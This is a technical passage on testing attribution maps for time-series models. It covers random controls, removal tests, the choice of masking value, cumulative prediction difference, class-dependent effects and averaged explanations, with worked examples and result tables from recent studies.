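A test result on real records means little unless it is compared with the result for random scores. *NVExplain* (2026), a study of forecasting models, makes this comparison. It replaces the top-scored time steps with averages. A forecast passes if it changes by at least a set amount, and clearly more than it does when random or bottom-ranked time steps are replaced. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that passed.

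| Data | Random | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical transformer | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 |
| Influenza | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 |

Attention weights did worse than random scores on two of the four datasets. Random scores passed up to 17% of the time, so passing on a single forecast is weak evidence that a map is reliable.

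The random scores should also hide cells in a pattern similar to the real map's. TSR tends to give high scores to whole hours, and hiding an hour can disturb a network more than hiding the same number of scattered cells. A fairer control for TSR shuffles the scores among the features within each hour. If the real map does no better than this control, it identifies the right hours but not the right features, which is the failure TSR is meant to fix.

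*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) adds a reversed ranking as a second control. *GARLIC* (2026) introduces a network for intensive-care data and compares the network's accuracy on full records, the top half of the cells, a random half and the bottom half. Accuracy should fall in that order, and a statistical test over five seeds supported this order throughout. But keeping half of the cells is a lenient test, because a map can pass it with many mistakes near the top of its ranking.

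### Removing the top cells and keeping only the top cells

Let $A_k$ be the top $k$% of cells in a map. Removing these cells gives the comprehensiveness score, and keeping only them gives the sufficiency score:

$$\text{Comp}_k=\big|S_c(X)-S_c(X_{\text{without }A_k})\big|,\qquad \text{Suff}_k=\big|S_c(X)-S_c(X_{\text{only }A_k})\big|$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. The area over the perturbation curve is the average of either measure over several values of $k$:

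$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\text{Comp}_k$$

where $K$ is the number of values. Islam and Fox also average over the model's outputs and, for forecasts, over the hours ahead.

The six-cell linear model used earlier predicts 2.3. Oxygen contributes +0.1, +2.0 and −0.2 over three hours, and blood pressure contributes −0.1, −0.5 and +1.0. The table shows how the prediction changes when the top one or two cells are removed or kept, with masked cells set to zero.

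| Ranking | Remove 1 / 2 | Average | Keep 1 / 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, by size | 2.0 / 3.0 | 2.50 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.50 |
| TSR | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Random, on average | 0.65 / 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.92 / 1.63 | 1.77 |

Integrated gradients does best on both measures, as expected, because its scores are the exact contributions. TSR picks blood pressure at hour 2 as its second cell instead of the cell at hour 3, which contributes more. Both rankings clearly beat random choice. However, keeping two correct cells gives a worse sufficiency score than keeping one (0.7 against 0.3), because the negative contributions that offset the second cell's positive one have been removed.

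The tests should measure how much the prediction changes, not how much accuracy falls. Jang and colleagues point out that accuracy depends on the true labels. If a network relies on a misleading reading, removing that reading can improve its accuracy, so a map that correctly marks the reading as relevant would score poorly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of such tests on breast scans, warns that results also depend on how many inputs the test removes together, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one.

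### Another masking value and another seed

The ranking should stay fixed while the test's masking value changes. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* does this with zeros, equal values and training averages.

The choice of replacement values can reverse a result. TempShap lost its lead over one-at-a-time masking when deleted cells were filled with predicted values instead of averages. Zhao and colleagues checked whether poor predictions explained the change. On one of the three datasets, the predicted values were sometimes less accurate than plain averages, but TempShap still won only 5 of 18 runs when that dataset was left out.

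The best way to rank TempShap's scores also changed with the replacement method. With averages as replacements, ranking by signed score had a slightly higher median result than ranking by absolute size (0.931 against 0.901, where higher means performance fell sooner). With predicted replacements, ranking by absolute size did much better (0.269 against 0.097).

Rerunning the calculation with a different random seed shows how much of a map is sampling noise. Zhao and colleagues did this with eight seeds for each of nine combinations of data and network. They looked at how the top feature's relevance was spread over time and compared it with the result of a much longer run. In eight of the nine combinations, less than about 2% of the relevance would have to move to other time steps to match the longer run. For the ninth, a transformer trained on exchange rates, it was 16%, which is too much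 to trust the finer details of the map.

A relevance map can change when the network is retrained with a new seed even if both maps are correct, because two networks can predict equally well from different readings.

### Tests that use the method's own mask

A removal test favours a method that hides readings in the same way as the test. The heart rates from earlier show this for a linear model. When ablation replaces readings with the training average, it ranks the fast heart rate at hour 3 first. When it replaces them with values from a patient steady at 120, it ranks the normal rate at hour 1 first. Each ranking wins the removal test that uses the same masking value. The rankings differ, although the model is the same, because they measure the effects of different replacements.

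Published comparisons often test a method with the same kind of replacement that defines its scores. Menadjiev and colleagues found that their method beat all twelve alternatives on each of six datasets when the test removed stretches with the kind of generated replacement the method itself uses. This shows that the method measures the effect of that replacement well, but it is weaker evidence about other ways of removing a stretch. On synthetic series, a neutral filler turned the method's score negative. A comparison of two methods should therefore include at least one masking value that neither uses.

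### Networks that fail on strange inputs

Like the masks discussed earlier, removal tests produce unrealistic inputs. The prediction may change because the record looks strange rather than because the network lost information it needed. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* calls evaluations that rely on such inputs unreliable. This problem affects the sufficiency test more than the comprehensiveness test because the sufficiency test replaces most of the record.

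Comparing with random scores helps here too, since removing randomly chosen cells also produces strange records. If removing the top-scored cells changes the prediction no more than removing random ones, the change can't be used to judge the map.

Another remedy is to mask the top cells in every training and test series and train a new network. Because the new network has been trained on masked series, poor performance is more likely to mean that information is missing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites an earlier image benchmark in which several attribution methods did little better than random under this test. *TimeSliver* (2026), which proposes a classifier that explains its own predictions, masks both training and test series.

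Retraining tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original network uses systolic blood pressure and ignores mean pressure. A network retrained without the systolic readings can learn the same thing from mean pressure and predict just as well, so a correct map of the original network would fail the test. Realistic replacements have a similar weakness, because a good generator can reconstruct the systolic reading from the mean one, leaving the prediction unchanged. If a user wants to know what the existing network relies on, a simple mask with a random control is often easier to interpret than retraining or realistic replacements.

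### Contributions that cancel

Removing several cells together can hide their effects. In the example below, four readings contribute +3, −3, +1 and +1 to a linear prediction. A correct map ranks the first two highest, and a poor map ranks the last two highest.

| Map | Top two contributions | Change when both go together | Changes added one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3, −3 | 0 | 6 |
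| Poor | +1, +1 | 2 | 2 |

The usual test ranks the poor map first. To fix this, Jang and colleagues proposed cumulative prediction difference (CPD), the measure behind TIMING's results in the last section. For the top $K$ cells, removed one at a time, it is

$$\text{CPD}(X)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|S(X_k)-S(X_{k+1})\big\|_1$$

Here $X_k$ is the series after removing the top $k$ cells, $S$ is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute changes over the classes. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-scored cells first, and lower values are better.

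In their results on MIMIC-III, the ranking of methods depends strongly on the choice of test. The first column shows results for removing the top 20% of cells together, and the second shows results for removing the top 50 cells one by one.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (× 100) | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Mask | 23.37 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 12.69 | 0.013 |
| Dynamask | 1.63 | 0.052 |
| TIMING | 0.44 | 0.366 |
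| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients ranks last of the five on comprehensiveness and second on CPD. Much of this difference depends on how its signed scores are ranked. Masking the top 10% of inputs by absolute score left 97.4% of predicted outcomes unchanged. Ranking by signed score, with positive contributions first, reduced this to 85.5%, better than Extremal Mask's 93.0%. Both rankings came from the same map, so the usual test had mostly measured whether the removed contributions had the same sign.

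Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between positive and negative readings during removal can inflate CPD. Consider an alarm that sounds whenever the contributions add up to more than zero. Four readings contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2, and the rest of the record contributes 1. If the user removes the two positive readings first, the alarm changes state twice. If the user alternates between positive and negative readings, it changes state four times, which doubles CPD even though the same four readings are removed.

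CPD also depends on the order of tied cells. ContraLSP can give many cells a score of exactly 1, and if more than 50 cells tie at the top, which 50 are removed depends on how the software breaks ties. This may contribute to ContraLSP's very low CPD. The published comparison includes no random ranking, so it is unclear whether 0.013 is better than chance.

For signed maps, *TimeSliver* offers a simpler test that treats positive and negative time steps separately. Removing the most negative steps should raise the score of the predicted class. A user can likewise remove only the most positive steps and check that the score falls. Testing them separately keeps the two effects from cancelling out and also checks the signs.

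### One class passes and the other fails

Removal tests can give good results for one class and poor results for another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found this on four real datasets with one feature each. They used the degradation score, which compares removing the lowest-scored cells first with removing the highest-scored cells first:

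$$\text{DS}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(p^{\text{low}}_k-p^{\text{top}}_k\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the explained class after $k$ removals. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a good map should score well above zero.

On the FordA dataset, integrated gradients had an average score of 0.173 with zeros as the masking value. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores, which gave 0.000. For two classes of equal size, this subtraction leaves the score of the worse class, so one class scored about 0.35 and the other scored 0.

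They suspect that the masking value resembles what the network associates with one class. For example, a network that predicts death in hospital might predict survival unless the readings are alarming. Replacing a survivor's readings with averages would then leave the prediction at survival, however good the map is. In the hospital data of Islam and Fox, only a tenth of the patients died, so an average over all patients would mostly reflect survivors. Reporting the results by class takes no extra work.

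#### A synthetic study of the cause

In a follow-up study, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) asked whether the maps are actually worse for one class or only look worse under the removal test. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, they planted signals in noise so that they could compare the test's results with known answers.

Each series had one feature and 150 time steps. The signal was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, at a random position. In four datasets, the signal in class 1 was twice as tall as in class 0. In the other four, it was twice as long, 60 time steps instead of 30. Each dataset had 1,000 training series and 300 test series. The researchers trained two convolutional networks on each dataset and explained them with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

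They scored every map in two ways. The first was the degradation score, with zeros or random noise as replacements. The second was the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for the share of planted time steps $q$ so that random scores get zero on average:

$$\text{adjusted area}=\frac{\text{area}-q}{1-q}$$

The maps scored better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when they were checked against the planted signals, but better for class 0 in six of the eight under the removal test. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two measures was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.291 depending on the dataset and class.

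For example, in one of the networks, all three methods located the tall sine waves better than the low ones. Occlusion's adjusted area was 0.681 for the tall waves and 0.308 for the low ones. But with zeros as replacements, the removal test gave the low waves a higher score for all three methods.

Baer and colleagues conclude that the maps do differ in quality between classes, but that removal tests do not reliably show which class has the better maps. The tests measure how sensitive the network is to the removed cells, not whether a map has located the planted signal.

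The conclusion should make users cautious about removal tests, but it does not prove that the test was wrong each time. As in the 2020 benchmark, the planted answer rests on the assumption that a network uses the whole signal, but a network may need only the edges to detect a level shift. In the datasets with signals of different lengths, the test removed twice as many time steps from class 1 as from class 0, so the two degradation scores are not directly comparable. This difference does not explain the sine-wave result, where both classes had signals of the same length. The study did not test multivariate series or TSR.

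### Averaging maps over many examples

A user who wants to know what a network relies on in general can average its maps over many examples, but positive and negative scores can cancel, sometimes completely. In a linear model explained with integrated gradients, if the reference is the average of the examples, every cell's signed average is exactly zero, however much the model uses the cell. Averaging within each class, or averaging absolute scores, avoids this.

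Averaging relevance by time step, unlike averaging by feature, also requires the series to be aligned. Hour 10 may fall during a crisis for one patient and after recovery for another, in which case the average map shows no crisis.

Identifying the top features takes fewer examples than estimating their scores. In forecasting tests by Zhao and colleagues, the four most important features stayed the same after a few dozen series, well before their average scores settled.

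#### Direct and indirect influence

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that averaged scores cannot show which inputs a forecasting model uses directly. Successive readings depend on each other, so an early reading can appear important merely because it predicts a later one.

The critique defines the average influence of the first of two readings as

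$$\Phi_1=\mathbb E\Big[\big|\,\mathbb E[f(X)\mid x_1]-\mathbb E[f(X)]\,\big|\Big]$$

$\Phi_1$ measures how far, on average, knowing $x_1$ moves the expected forecast. Let $x_2=0.5\,x_1$ plus noise. The model $f_1=x_2$ ignores $x_1$, while $f_2=x_2-x_1$ uses it directly. Knowing $x_1$ shifts the expected forecast by $0.5$ times the deviation of $x_1$ from its mean for $f_1$, and by $-0.5$ times that deviation for $f_2$. These shifts have the same absolute value, so $\Phi_1$ is the same for both models and no threshold can separate them.

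The mathematics is right, but it applies to scores that let the second reading change along with the first. Ablation and integrated gradients hold the second reading fixed when they score the first. In the critique's own experiment, Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, gave the first reading 0.00 when the model ignored it and 0.42 when the model used it. TimeSHAP gave it 0.00 and 0.22. Both methods separated the two models, although according to the critique's proof sketch, Shapley values should credit the unused reading.

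Its stronger evidence is the pair of models described earlier, which always make the same forecast but get different scores. Of the eleven methods in the experiment, only Dynamask counts as correct on all three models, even though it gave the directly used reading a score of just 0.01. When another method, TS-MULE, gave the same score to a reading the model doesn't use, that counted as an error.

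The critique proposes that an input should score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. But if $x_2$ is an exact multiple of $x_1$, each determines the other, so applying this rule strictly gives both zero even though the forecast depends on them. Ablation has the same problem with redundant readings. The critique also proposes recording influence separately for each pair of variables and each delay, but it does not yet offer a working method that meets its own conditions.

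#### Choosing channels and time points by average score

Averaged scores can still help reduce the amount of data. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) uses them to choose which features, or channels, to keep when training large classifiers. Its procedure, drXAI, trains a fast classifier and explains its predictions for at most 50 series per class, using ablation or Shapley value sampling. It then ranks the channels twice, once by the absolute value of their average score and once by their average absolute score. It cuts each ranking where the scores level off and keeps only the channels that pass both cuts.

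In a synthetic test, 20 of 40 channels carried the signal. The procedure never picked a useless channel, but the masking value strongly affected how many useful ones it found. With the average of the class averages as the masking value, ablation found 19 and Shapley sampling found 9. With zeros, they found 4 and 2. Some of the difference may come from where the automatic cutoff fell rather than from the rankings.

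The table shows results for four real datasets, with accuracy averaged over three large classifiers trained on the selected channels.

| Channels kept | Data removed | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.665 |
| Shapley sampling, class averages as mask | 82% | 0.692 |
| Ablation, zeros as mask | 89% | 0.689 |
| Shapley sampling, zeros as mask | 89% | 0.666 |
| Ablation, class averages as mask | 80% | 0.665 |
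| ECP | 65% | 0.697 |
| ECS | 69% | 0.688 |
| TSelect | 83% | 0.519 |

The four attribution-based selections removed at least 80% of the data and matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy with all channels, though none of the gains was statistically significant. Ablation did better here when it replaced values with zeros, the opposite of the result on synthetic data.

To select time points, Serramazza and colleagues split single-feature series into 20 equal windows and scored each one. In a synthetic series of 20,000 time steps, Shapley sampling with class averages kept exactly the 10,000 that could contain the signal, and ablation kept 9,000 of them. On five real datasets of up to 44,100 time steps, ablation with class averages removed 80% of the data, and accuracy stayed close to that of the full series. One transformer ran out of memory on the longest series but could train on the reduced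 version. On four datasets where it could also train on the full series, the whole procedure took about a tenth as long with the reduced data.

These results are compatible with the July 2026 critique because the two papers test different claims. Serramazza and colleagues test whether the selected data contain enough information for a new classifier. A channel that matters only because it predicts another can still help that classifier, and keeping it wastes some memory at worst. The critique is about which inputs an existing model uses directly, which good accuracy after retraining cannot show. For example, ECP reached the highest accuracy in the table by comparing the average series of each class, without explaining any model.
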